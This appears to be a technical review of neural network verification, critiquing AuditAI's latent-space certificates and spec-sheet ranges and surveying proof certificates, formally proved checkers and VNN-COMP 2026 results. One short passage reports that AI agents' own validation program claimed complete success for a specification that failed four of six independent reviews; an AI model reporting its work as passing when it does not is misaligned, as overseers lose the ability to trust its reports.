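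The paper's introduction probably reports an error rate as an accuracy. It says AuditAI tolerates 25% larger pixel variations on ImageNet "for the same overall verified accuracy of 88%", but the comparison gives a verified error of 0.88, which is a verified accuracy of only 12%. The detailed results support the comparison's figures of 0.88 and 0.50, with an average verified error of 0.89 for ε = 0.02 and 0.51 for ε = 0.01. Even the smallest ε gives a verified accuracy of only 80%. A smaller one might have reached 88%, but the paper lists none.

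That would not explain why the gain is 25% in one place and 20% or 17% in another. The introduction also claims gains of 22% for X-rays, 19% for towers and 24% for portraits, but the paper gives no detailed results for these. The safer figure for ImageNet is a gain of 17 to 20%, at settings where at least half the images fail.

### New X-rays and realistic images

To imitate deployment in a different hospital, Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained classifiers on CheXpert with ε = 1 and ran them on 5,000 X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health collection. AuditAI's pneumonia classifier was right on 84% of them and the pixel-based one on 80%. For edema, the figures were 86% and 81%. The standard deviations were 3 to 5 percentage points, about as large as the differences.

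The AuditAI researchers think their method did better because its wider verified range was more likely to contain the new images. They do not report how many of the 5,000 images fell inside that range, or whether the classifier was more accurate on those. The encoder could also explain the result, since it came from a generative model trained on all of CheXpert. The test only compared accuracy with that of another certified model, so it does not show whether a hospital would gain anything by following the spec sheet.

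Another experiment measured how far a latent code can move before the generated X-rays stop looking real. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a real and a generated X-ray side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They made 2,000 judgements for each ε. They picked the real X-ray about half the time up to ε = 1, as they would by guessing, and more than 70% of the time from ε = 4. Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that a spec sheet should leave out ranges with unrealistic images, which would remove the pneumonia result at ε = 4.

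This is a sensible precaution, but the workers were not radiologists, and an X-ray can look convincing without showing the intended disease. A more direct check of the specification used an existing pneumonia classifier. On 1,000 generated images for each ε, its output matched the intended label for 85% at ε = 0.5, 84% at 1, 81% at 1.5 and 75% at 2. Bharadhwaj and colleagues call the images "highly reliable". Some of the disagreements are surely the classifier's mistakes. But where the classifier was right, the specification required the wrong diagnosis for that code, so a model that met the specification would be making an error.

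### From the latent code back to the image

Theorem 1 covers the classifier head, so every proof starts from a latent code. The small head from the previous section, with pneumonia score ReLU(z₁ + z₂) and healthy score ReLU(z₁) + 1, shows what can go wrong before the latent code is produced. For the pneumonia X-ray with code (1, 2), interval bounds proved the diagnosis for every brightness entry z₁ from 0.5 to 1.5, with z₂ fixed at 2.

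Suppose a technician brightens the X-ray a little and the encoder returns (1.3, 0.5). The brightness entry is well within the range, but the second entry has also moved, and the head now scores "healthy" at 2.3 and "pneumonia" at 1.8. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply to this code. For the proof to cover a real change in brightness, someone would have to show that the encoder moves only the first entry, and by no more than 0.5.

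Bharadhwaj and colleagues looked for such failures. They changed the brightness of tower photographs directly in the pixels, took 1,000 images that AuditAI had certified, and counted how many an attacker could get misclassified by altering pixels. The count was 96 at ε = 0.5 and 85 at ε = 1.5. If the head's proofs are sound, the altered image in each genuine case has a code outside the certified range.

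Bharadhwaj and colleagues counted the 96 images with CROWN-IBP, which is incomplete, so the count may include images that are safe but hard to verify. The number that an attacker could exploit is at most 96, and may be much lower. A search for attacks would have given a minimum. The paper doesn't say how far the pixels could move in this test. Bharadhwaj and colleagues take the low counts as evidence that their certificates hold for real pixel changes. That is reasonable for the 1,000 photographs of towers they tested, but it does not extend the theorem to the encoder.

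Other researchers call this problem the embedding gap. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) sets out what it would take to close it. A function e turns a real object x into numbers, the network f processes them, and a function u turns the result back into something meaningful. The first step is to prove a property of f. The second is to prove that the whole chain u(f(e(x))) has the property the user cares about, and the third is to prove that the larger program containing the chain has it too. *Vehicle* (2024) describes a specification language built around this division.

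The extra steps are easy when e is a simple formula. If e divides a speed in metres per second by 100, a proof for inputs between 0 and 0.5 is a proof for speeds up to 50 metres per second. In AuditAI, e is a large trained network, and it can't be checked against a formula because there is none for the pose of a face in a photograph.

The gap is even wider for text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, consider a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. The encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier proves that every point in some region around that list gets the same classification. Most points in the region don't correspond to any sentence, so a proof may cover very few real questions. The region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. In their example, a user who likes to chat to a human asks the chatbot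 whether it is one, and a language model rephrases this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the encoder places this sentence inside the region, the proof guarantees that the chatbot will misclassify it.

Casadio and colleagues found that smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences. They got better results on both counts by encoding a sentence together with many rephrasings, then drawing a box around the encodings and rotating it to fit more tightly. Besides the share of regions verified, they recommend that researchers report how many new rephrasings fall inside the verified regions and how often a region contains a sentence with a different meaning. An auditor of image models could do the same with photographs whose pose or brightness is known.

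All of this requires a trustworthy standard for what an image shows. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) explains that either a generator or an attribute detector can be verified if the other is trusted. In AuditAI the generative model is the trusted component, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is only as interpretable as that model. Someone other than the designer therefore has to supply the model or vouch for it.

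### How the spec sheet merges ranges

Even with a perfect encoder, there is a gap between the auditor's proofs and the spec sheet. Each proof concerns one image, but the hospital needs a rule for images that nobody has seen yet. Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggest merging the ranges around all the training images into a single one. For entry i of the code, with a radius of ε around each training image, their example of such a rule gives

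lower end = mean of (zᵢ − ε) − standard deviation of (zᵢ − ε)

upper end = mean of (zᵢ + ε) + standard deviation of (zᵢ + ε).

Subtracting or adding a constant doesn't change a standard deviation, so the merged range is the mean of the codes, plus or minus the standard deviation and ε. The user relies on the model for a new image if entry i of the image's code lies in this range.

If two training images have codes −1 and 1 and the radius is 0.5, the proofs cover [−1.5, −0.5] and [0.5, 1.5]. The codes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the merged range is [−1.5, 1.5]. No proof covers the part of that range between −0.5 and 0.5.

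A model can pass the audit and still be wrong there. Suppose both images show pneumonia, and the model's healthy score minus its pneumonia score is 0.4 − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), which equals 0.4 − |z|. Interval bounds prove that this difference is at most −0.1 on both certified ranges, so the model passes. But at z = 0 the difference is +0.4, so the model answers "healthy", and a hospital following the spec sheet would rely on that answer.

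The rule can also exclude images that did pass. With codes 0, 0 and 3 and a radius of 0.1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the merged range runs from about −0.51 to 2.51. The third image's code lies outside that range even though the auditor certified the image's neighbourhood. As written, the rule uses the codes of all training images, whether or not their proofs succeeded, so the merged range depends only on the codes and ε. The proofs affect only the verified error that the spec sheet lists beside the range.

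Listing the certified ranges separately would avoid the false coverage at 0, but each proof would still vary only one entry and keep all the others at that image's values. The two-entry head was certified for z₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 only at z₂ = 2. A new X-ray with the code (1, 0.5) has the same brightness entry as the certified image, but the head gives it 2 for "healthy" and 1.5 for "pneumonia". In a code with hundreds of entries, a new image will almost never match a certified one in all entries but one, so the single-entry proofs, taken literally, cover almost no future patients.

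### Checking each new image

An obvious repair is to drop the merged range and recompute the bound for every new image. The hospital would encode the X-ray, let the chosen entry vary by ε around its new value, and propagate that range through the head. With five layers, this takes negligible computation. The proof would then use the actual values of all the other entries.

The hospital does not know the right diagnosis for a new patient, so it can only check whether the model's answer stays the same. For the X-ray with the code (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.2, the healthy score is at least 1.8 and the pneumonia score is at most 1.7. These bounds prove that the model answers "healthy" throughout the range, even if the patient has pneumonia and that answer is wrong.

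Such a check can still identify images on which a slight change in brightness might alter the diagnosis, so that a radiologist can look at them. An auditor could also take a fresh set of labelled X-rays, select those for which the answer provably stays constant, and report how often that answer is right. This figure would be more useful to the hospital than a merged range, but it would still be a sample statistic and would leave the encoder unexamined.

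### Other ways to specify in human terms

If the feature has a formula, the auditor does not need a learned code. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) describes adding layers in front of the model that convert a quantity such as a change in brightness into the corresponding change in the pixels. Any verifier that handles ordinary distance ranges can then treat the amount of brightening as the input. The proof covers the entire model, including the part AuditAI assigns to the encoder, and the auditor has no generator to validate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues object that such methods capture a more limited range of variations. That is true of changes without a simple formula, such as a different facial expression, but for brightness the formula seems clearly preferable.

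For richer scenes, *Generate and Verify* (2020) includes the image generator in the proof. The generator is a network that turns a few meaningful numbers into an image. The network under test takes that image as input, and the verifier treats the two networks as one. AuditAI rejected this approach because pixel ranges become too wide, and the intermediate image in *Generate and Verify* is only 16 by 16 pixels. The guarantee covers infinitely many images, as long as the generator renders them accurately.

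Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, offer a way to test that. They start from pairs of images, one an altered version of the other, and train a generator g that takes an image x and a latent vector z and returns an altered x. The permitted alterations of x are then

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

They define two properties of a good set. It should contain a close approximation to each real alteration, and real alterations should be likely under the generator. They prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, the kind of generator they use, achieves both to a degree that depends on how well it was trained.

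An auditor can measure the first property on held-out pairs by searching for the z that best reproduces the altered image. For twelve common corruptions of small photographs, such as fog, blur and compression, the average error of the best match was 0.005, against 0.029 for a random draw from the set. An auditor can also tell which corruptions a given ε covers. A radius of 5 includes all the motion blur and compression but leaves out frost, fog and snow. AuditAI needs no pairs, which makes it easier to apply, but it has no comparable test of its latent ranges. For X-rays, a hospital would have to collect pairs, such as images of the same patient at two exposures.

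Wong and Kolter certified their classifiers by randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise of size σ to the latent vector z, classifies 10,000 generated images, and takes the majority answer. The larger the majority, the further z can move without changing the answer, up to about 3.2σ if all 10,000 agree. The generated images pass through the whole classifier, so the guarantee covers more than its head. However, it applies to the majority vote, and each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. With the largest noise, they certified 39.4% of the test images at ε = 3.9, the median size of the real corruptions, and none at ε = 10.2, the 75th percentile. A different classifier, trained on attacks, still classified 55.6% of images correctly under attack at ε = 10.2. As with pixel ranges, many images that withstand attack still can't be certified.

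Some requirements are about the reasons for an answer. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) describe a language in which a domain expert can write such requirements. One example is that whenever the model classifies an image as "truck", the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present in the image than "ears". They measure a concept's strength with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which assigns similar codes to images and texts that match. They fit a linear map from the classifier's internal code to CLIP's image code, then compare the mapped code with CLIP's code for captions that mention wheels.

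This would give an auditor some independence, since the concepts come from CLIP rather than the designer. The proof then depends on how CLIP represents wheels and on the accuracy of the map, which Mangal and colleagues fit to training images. They use labelled images to check that the concept strengths agree with human judgement, and this evidence is again statistical.

Someone must turn each requirement into a query that a verifier accepts. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines the new version of a standard language for these queries. The language can express more than robustness, and it defines each query's meaning mathematically so that different verifiers interpret it in the same way. Writing a query still takes a specialist, and Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) try to automate this work in *Talking with Verifiers*. One of their examples requires a model to classify a bird correctly even when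 something covers its beak. No fixed set of pixels can express this requirement, because the beak's position varies between photographs.

In their system, a language model reads the sentence and extracts the object ("beak") and the operation ("cover"). An object detector draws a box around the beak in a particular photograph, and a user approves or rejects the box. The system then writes an ordinary local-robustness query for the pixels inside the box, which an existing verifier can process unchanged.

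Elboher and colleagues tested the translation on bird photographs and on a table of German credit applicants. The two language models they tried identified the object or attribute correctly in 85 to 98% of cases and the operation in 95 to 100%. In the credit data, finding the right attribute only requires looking up a column, and the system always succeeded. Finding the right part of a bird was much harder. The best single setting of the detector was right in 55% of cases and the worst in 23%, while at least one of the four settings was right in 83%. Elboher and colleagues also describe a version for sound recordings, but have not built its detector.

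The 83% is attainable only if someone at the approval step can tell which box is right. If the verifier receives a box around the wing by mistake, it will return a valid proof about the wing. Checking the box requires no knowledge of neural networks, so an auditor could show it to an ornithologist, or in the hospital's case to a radiologist. Each query concerns a single photograph, and the evaluation measured how well the system translated requirements, not how often the verifier then proved them.

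## Proof certificates that a second program can check

Even with the right query, an auditor who reports "proved" is relying on the program that gave the answer. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, says current verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and cites several reports of verifiers that declared an unsafe network safe. A method that is sound in theory can still give wrong answers because the code has a bug or the computer rounds its numbers. The misprints in AuditAI's appendix show that a small error can be enough to make an answer wrong.

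An auditor can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it. When the verifier finds no counterexample, it usually returns only "unsat" (unsatisfiable), meaning that no input satisfies the description of a violation. The audit depends on this answer, but the auditor has nothing to inspect.

Proving the verifier itself correct would remove the need to check its results, but Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, consider this close to infeasible for a mature tool. They take their approach from proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997. A program's supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient runs a small checker on the proof before running the program. Finding the proof may take much ingenuity and computation, but the recipient only has to trust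 the checker. For neural networks, the attached proof is the verifier's certificate.

### Farkas certificates

Once the mode of every relevant ReLU is fixed, a query consists of linear constraints. By the Farkas lemma, if a list of linear inequalities has no solution, one can always multiply each inequality by a suitable number that is zero or positive and add the results to get an impossible statement. These multipliers are the certificate. For example, x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2 (that is, x ≥ 2) have no common solution, and multiplying both by 1 and adding gives 0 ≤ −1.

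Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, spells out what a checker has to confirm. For constraints Av ≤ b on a list of variables v, and a list of multipliers λ, it tests that

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The second condition makes the variables cancel, and the third makes the remaining statement false. Finding λ takes a linear-programming solver, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

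*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) brought such certificates to Marabou, a complete verifier that combines linear programming with case splits, as Reluplex does. Marabou stores a query as equations that describe the network's layers and a lower and an upper bound for every variable. Its certificate has one multiplier, possibly negative, for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives a single equation with zero on the right. It then computes the largest possible value of the left side, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If this value is below zero, the equation cannot hold.

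Desmartin and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

z1 = 2·x1 + x2, f1 = ReLU(z1)

z2 = x2 − x1, f2 = ReLU(z2)

y = 2·f2 − f1.

The specification is that y never lies between 4 and 5. The verifier assumes the opposite, 4 ≤ y ≤ 5, and looks for a contradiction. Interval bounds place f1 in [0, 3] and f2 in [0, 1]. The certificate gives the output equation the multiplier 1 and every other equation the multiplier 0, which leaves

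2·f2 − f1 − y = 0.

The left side is largest when f2 is 1, f1 is 0 and y is 4, and then it equals 2 − 0 − 4 = −2. It can never reach zero, so no input produces an output in the forbidden range.

### The tree of cases

Most queries need case splits, so a full Marabou certificate is a tree. Each branching point records a split, usually on whether one ReLU passes its input through or returns zero, and each leaf holds the multipliers for the linear constraints that apply there. At each split, the checker confirms that the ReLU exists in the network and tightens the bounds for the two branches. At each leaf, it adds up the constraints, weighted by their multipliers. It doesn't have to choose splits or solve linear programs, the tasks that account for most of a verifier's complexity. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, the check doesn't need division either, which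 makes it less sensitive to rounding. If rounding led the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the check fails at that leaf and the user gets a warning.

The example tree from Desmartin and colleagues has one split, on f2. If that neuron returns zero, the left side of the output equation is at most 0 − 0 − 4 = −4. If it passes its input through, f2 can still be as large as 1 and the maximum is −2, as before. The split was unnecessary, since the same multipliers work without it. A certificate records the verifier's actual search, which need not give the shortest proof.

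Verifiers also avoid some splits by deducing tighter bounds from the ReLUs, and the certificate has to justify these deductions too. For example, the network of Bunel and colleagues from the first section has inputs x1 and x2 between −2 and 2, neurons a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(−x1 − x2), and output y = −a − b. The output must stay above −5, so a violation would mean y ≤ −5. In the branch where x1 + x2 is zero or positive, the left side of the output equation a + b + y = 0 is at most 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, so it can still equal 0 and there is no contradiction. But the input to b is now zero or negative, so b must be 0. The maximum then falls to 4 + 0 − 5 = −1, which contradicts the equation and closes the leaf. The step from "the input is at most 0" to "b is at most 0" uses the shape of the ReLU, so no sum of linear equations can justify it. Marabou records it as a separate lemma with its own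 proof rule. Without the lemma, the verifier would have to split on b as well.

Certificates can be very long, because the tree may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A general method for keeping them short would settle a major open problem by proving that NP equals coNP, which may well be false. Certificates make a finished proof easier to trust, but large networks remain hard to verify.

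### A checker with its own soundness proof

Marabou came with a checker written in C++ that uses rounded arithmetic and that nobody had proved correct. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote another in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker works with exact numbers, so rounding cannot affect it. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, no assignment of values satisfies the query at its root. The proof follows the structure of the tree. At a leaf, it applies a version of the Farkas lemma, which they also proved in Imandra. At a split, it shows that any solution of the query must satisfy at least one of the two branches, so if both branches are impossible, the query is too.

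They tested it on a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles and on a controller for a mobile robot.

| | Collision prediction | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates Marabou produced | 293 | 213 |
| Certificates tested (under 5 MB) | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to verify | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average check in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average check in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

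Both checkers accepted every certificate. The Imandra check took 4.56 to 4.76 times as long on average as the original verification and C++ check together. Checking the proof therefore took longer than finding it, although certificates are supposed to make checking the faster step. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that exact arithmetic and storing data in simple lists slow the check, and they expect better data structures to help. An auditor can easily wait 27 seconds per query. One sensible arrangement would be to use the C++ checker while the designer is still revising the model, and the proved Imandra checker for the final version.

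The test favoured small proofs. Desmartin and colleagues left out 50 certificates of 5 MB or more and switched off some of the ReLU lemmas, which are essential for larger networks. The Imandra program can process those lemmas, but its soundness proof doesn't cover them yet. Marabou also produces no certificates for curved activations such as the sigmoid, because it can only approximate them.

### Smaller certificates

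A verifier stores lemmas as it finds them, before it knows which ones the proof will need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how to remove the unneeded ones each time the verifier closes a leaf. The method starts from the leaf's multipliers and lists the bounds that the sum uses. If a bound came from a lemma, the method keeps that lemma and examines its proof in the same way. It then removes the lemmas it never reached.

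Their example has an output y = f2 + 2·f3, where f2 and f3 are ReLU outputs and therefore never negative. The query asks whether y can be −1 or less. Before reaching its conclusion, the verifier learns that both neurons always return zero, and stores one lemma for each. The leaf then uses the equation

−f1 + b3 − 2·f2 − 4·f3 + 2·y = 0,

where f1 is another ReLU output and b3 is the input to f3. With b3 ≤ 0 from the second lemma, the left side is at most −2. Only the lower bound of f2 appears in this sum, so the lemma about f2's upper bound is superfluous.

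The other lemma is also unnecessary. Without it, b3 can be as large as 1 in the example, but the left side is still at most −1. A further step in the method of Isac and colleagues looks for such dependencies and keeps only a minimal set. Their best version made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. The method trims the verifier's proof and does not look for a simpler one. A much simpler proof exists in this example. Since f2 + 2·f3 cannot be negative, it cannot equal −1, and a single multiplier on the output equation proves this.

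Shrinking the network before verifying it should also shrink the certificate. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this without losing the guarantee. The verifier removes neurons with similar ranges and replaces their combined effect on the next layer with an interval. Suppose y = 2·h1 − h2 + h3, with h1 between 0.4 and 0.5 and h2 between 0.4 and 0.6. The first two terms add up to between 0.2 and 0.6, so the smaller network can use y = h3 + r, where r is any number in that interval. The smaller network's possible outputs then include every output of the original.

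The certificate then has two parts. One proves that the smaller network meets the specification, and the other proves that its outputs cover those of the original network. Without the second part, the auditor would have no proof about the network the hospital will use. If the smaller network violates the specification where the original does not, the verifier restores some detail and tries again. It produces certificates only after an attempt succeeds, so it doesn't write long proofs for versions it will discard. The paper describes work in progress and gives no measurements, so the expected saving is unconfirmed.

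### Proving a simple certifier correct

If the calculation is simple enough, one can skip certificates and prove that the program performing it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this for a method that bounds how steeply a network's scores can change. They had found errors in an existing program of this kind, some in its code and one due to rounding, that could make it certify answers that were not robust. The research behind that program included a mathematical argument for the method but not for the code.

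For each pair of classes, the program computes a number L such that moving the input by a distance ε changes the difference between the two scores by at most εL. An answer is robust if the winning score leads every other score by more than εL for that pair. If L is 4 and the lead is 2, the answer is safe at ε = 0.3, where the difference can change by at most 1.2, but the program will not certify it at ε = 0.5. Distance is the straight-line distance over all pixels, so these values of ε are not comparable with limits on the change in each pixel.

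To find L, the program multiplies the maximum amounts by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. ReLU never stretches a difference, so only the weights count. A common way to approximate the maximum stretch of a table of weights M approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a bound that is too small. Tobler and colleagues use a method that approaches it from above. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights, then repeats this for MᵀM and its successive squares, taking further square roots to undo the multiplication. For a table with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the true stretch is 4 and the successive bounds are 5, about 4.28 and about 4.05. Stopping this method early only makes the certifier more cautious.

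They proved the code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier, assuming a few standard mathematical facts. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the proved program certified 95.74% of the test answers as robust, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unproved program. Computing L took 17 minutes, after which each answer took about 8 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, computing L took 19 hours. The CIFAR-10 network classified 57.7% of the test images correctly, and 35.95% were both classified correctly and certified at ε = 0.141.

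A hospital could use such a program on each new X-ray, since it needs only the model's scores and the values of L. A certified answer is stable but may still be wrong, as with any check on an unlabelled image. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. AuditAI also relies on a fairly simple calculation, so having the auditor run a bound-propagation program that someone has proved correct looks more promising than using certificates. Checking a record of interval bounds would involve much the same arithmetic as computing them again. Certificates are more useful after a long branch-and-bound search.

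### Checkers written by AI agents

Few people have the expertise to write a checker and prove it sound. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents do all of this work for certificates from several kinds of general-purpose solver. The simplest kind solves problems with true-or-false variables, such as 3SAT. For example, the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" cannot all be true. A certificate of this first derives x. If x were false, y would have to be true to satisfy the first clause, and the second would then fail. With x true, y must be true to satisfy the third clause, and the fourth then fails. The certificate lists the clauses in the order they are needed, so the checker never has to search.

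The agents wrote a specification and a soundness proof in Isabelle, a long-established proof assistant, and generated a slow reference checker from them. For most certificate formats, they then wrote a second, faster checker and proved it correct with a different tool. A person reviewed the specifications but none of the code or proofs. Once a specification passed review, the system prevented the implementing agents from changing it. Each checker comes with a list of everything a user must still trust, such as compilers and the programs that read input files.

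On problems with only true-or-false variables, the fast checker matched the speed of the fastest checker without a soundness proof, using a single processor thread. A soundness proof therefore doesn't have to make a checker slow, although these certificates need no arithmetic with fractions, unlike Marabou's. Another of the new formats, for solvers that also handle arithmetic, includes Farkas steps with a fractional multiplier for each constraint. In Philipp's test, the checkers certified all 3,726 of these more general queries, but the queries came from the project's own programs. The checkers do not accept certificates from neural network verifiers, and the paper gives no evidence on how hard it would be to add this.

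Philipp also reports soundness errors in three existing proof checkers, so using a second program is not a safeguard by itself. A proof about the checker is also not enough if the specification is wrong. One specification failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own validation program reported complete success every time.

### Who searches and who checks

In AuditAI, the auditor runs the verifier. With certificates, the X-ray company can do the computationally heavy search on its own machines and submit the results with the model. It can use any verifier that writes a format the checker accepts, even a secret or buggy one, because the checker will reject a faulty certificate. The company would no longer fail the audit because the auditor picked an unsuitable verifier, as could have happened with the digit classifier of Zhang and colleagues. It can use what it knows about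 how the model was trained to choose a suitable method, without harming the audit.

The auditor still has to write the query. If the company supplied it, the company could add a false bound or leave out part of the input range, and a valid certificate would then not prove the property being audited. The auditor should build the equations from the submitted weights, take the bounds from the specification, and choose the test images. A missing certificate still counts as "not proved". But a company that disagrees with this result can keep searching and submit a certificate later, so it can appeal without depending on the auditor's judgement.

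If the auditor does the search instead, the certificate lets others check the auditor's work. A hospital or a regulator can repeat the check years later without the original verifier or any knowledge of how it worked. They need the model's weights, because these are the coefficients in Marabou's equations. Only parties to whom the company is willing to show its weights can therefore do the check, unless a cryptographic proof replaces the open certificate.

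### From the checked query to the running model

The theorem about the Imandra checker takes the query as given, so it cannot show that the query expresses what the hospital wants. In the small network above, the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1 gives y = 1. If the dangerous range started at 0.5 and someone typed 4 by mistake, the checker would accept the certificate even though this output is dangerous. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their proof to specifications written in Vehicle, the language that separates claims about the network from claims about the real objects its inputs represent. This would cover the translation into a query, but a person would still have to decide whether the specification is right.

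The network in the query may also differ from the one in use. Verifiers usually read a network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that the conversion to this format is largely manual and unverified, and that researchers generally assume a proof about the converted network also holds for the original. Deploying the ONNX file itself would avoid the conversion, but the software that runs it may still merge layers or choose different algorithms on different machines. The camera and image-processing software that supply the network's input matter too. One experiment the paper cites found a 6% difference in accuracy when they were included.

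A network with identical weights can give different outputs on different runs because computers round. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds down after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. Real hardware keeps many more digits, but a network performs many additions, and their order can change between runs when processors share the work. Most verifiers model the network as computing with exact real numbers, and researchers have found inputs on which the rounded network violates a property that a verifier had proved for the exact one.

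Exact arithmetic in the checker does not help with this, because it makes the proof about the ideal network more reliable but does not extend it to the rounded one. The certifier of Tobler and colleagues has the same limitation. It calculates exactly, but its specification assumes that the network does too, a gap they leave for future work. Networks that use whole numbers avoid part of the problem because the order of addition does not affect the result, but they need different verification methods. General software verification tools can analyze the actual program, but they scale poorly to code as large as a neural network's.

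For an ordinary network, the auditor could ask for a safety margin. If someone has shown that rounding never changes the difference between two scores by more than 0.001, a proof that "healthy minus pneumonia" is at most −0.001 also covers the running model. Rounding is very unlikely to matter in the worked example, where the sum misses zero by 2, but a borderline proof could fail to cover the running model. The bound on the rounding error depends on the order of operations, so it applies only to particular software on particular hardware, and the spec sheet would have to list both.

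## What current verifiers can prove and how often they are wrong

Without a certificate, an auditor has to judge a verifier by its record. The largest public record comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen verifiers performed on the main track's 3,373 queries.

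### Rules and scoring

Each query, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, whose time limits should add up to no more than six hours. A benchmark of 100 instances can therefore allow 3.6 minutes for each. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Ten of the thirteen ran on a type with a single graphics processor and 24 GB of graphics memory.

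A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150, and "unknown" or running out of time earns nothing. One error therefore cancels fifteen correct answers, and a team gains on average by answering whenever the chance of being wrong is below one in sixteen. An auditor would want a much lower chance of error. On each benchmark the best verifier scores 100 and the others are scored in proportion, so the maximum over the main track's 24 benchmarks is 2,400.

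The organisers usually don't know the right answer. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reported a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. In earlier years they allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples slightly outside the specification's limits, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. For example, if a specification covers brightness changes up to 0.5 and the network first fails at 0.50005, a proof of the specification is right, but the organisers might also have accepted 0.50005 as a counterexample.

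In 2026 a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the specified range, and the organisers computed the output themselves with a fixed version of standard software. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still got its points, because rounding could explain the difference. However, such a counterexample didn't count against a verifier that had reported a proof.

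This rule can leave contradictory answers unpenalized. One of the competition's additional benchmarks had 50 instances about adaptive cruise control. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN proved 34 of them, and another, Vibecheck, found counterexamples to 17. That adds up to 51, so the two gave opposite answers on at least one instance, and neither lost points.

### The ranking

The last column below counts incorrect results and missing counterexamples together.

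| Verifier | Score | Proved | Counterexamples | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
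| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner of the 2025 neural network verification competition solved 94% of the instances. It combines branch and bound with the linear bounds of CROWN and uses the same software library as AuditAI. It also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

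Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Evidently a small team can now build a competitive verifier quickly, which should make it easier for auditors to run several independent ones. Vibecheck had no recorded errors in one competition, but that is limited evidence that it is sound.

An auditor without specialist knowledge should expect less than the top scores. The developers choose the settings of their own verifiers, and the participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. The alpha-beta-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them jointly with another university. SuperSimple, which solved 46% of the instances, is a better guide to what a non-specialist could achieve. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote it as a baseline that runs a standard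 attack and then computes CROWN bounds without branching.

### What the error counts include and miss

The error column includes both invalid counterexamples and false "proved" results. An invalid counterexample does little harm because the auditor can check it by running the model, but a false "proved" result could let a dangerous model pass the audit.

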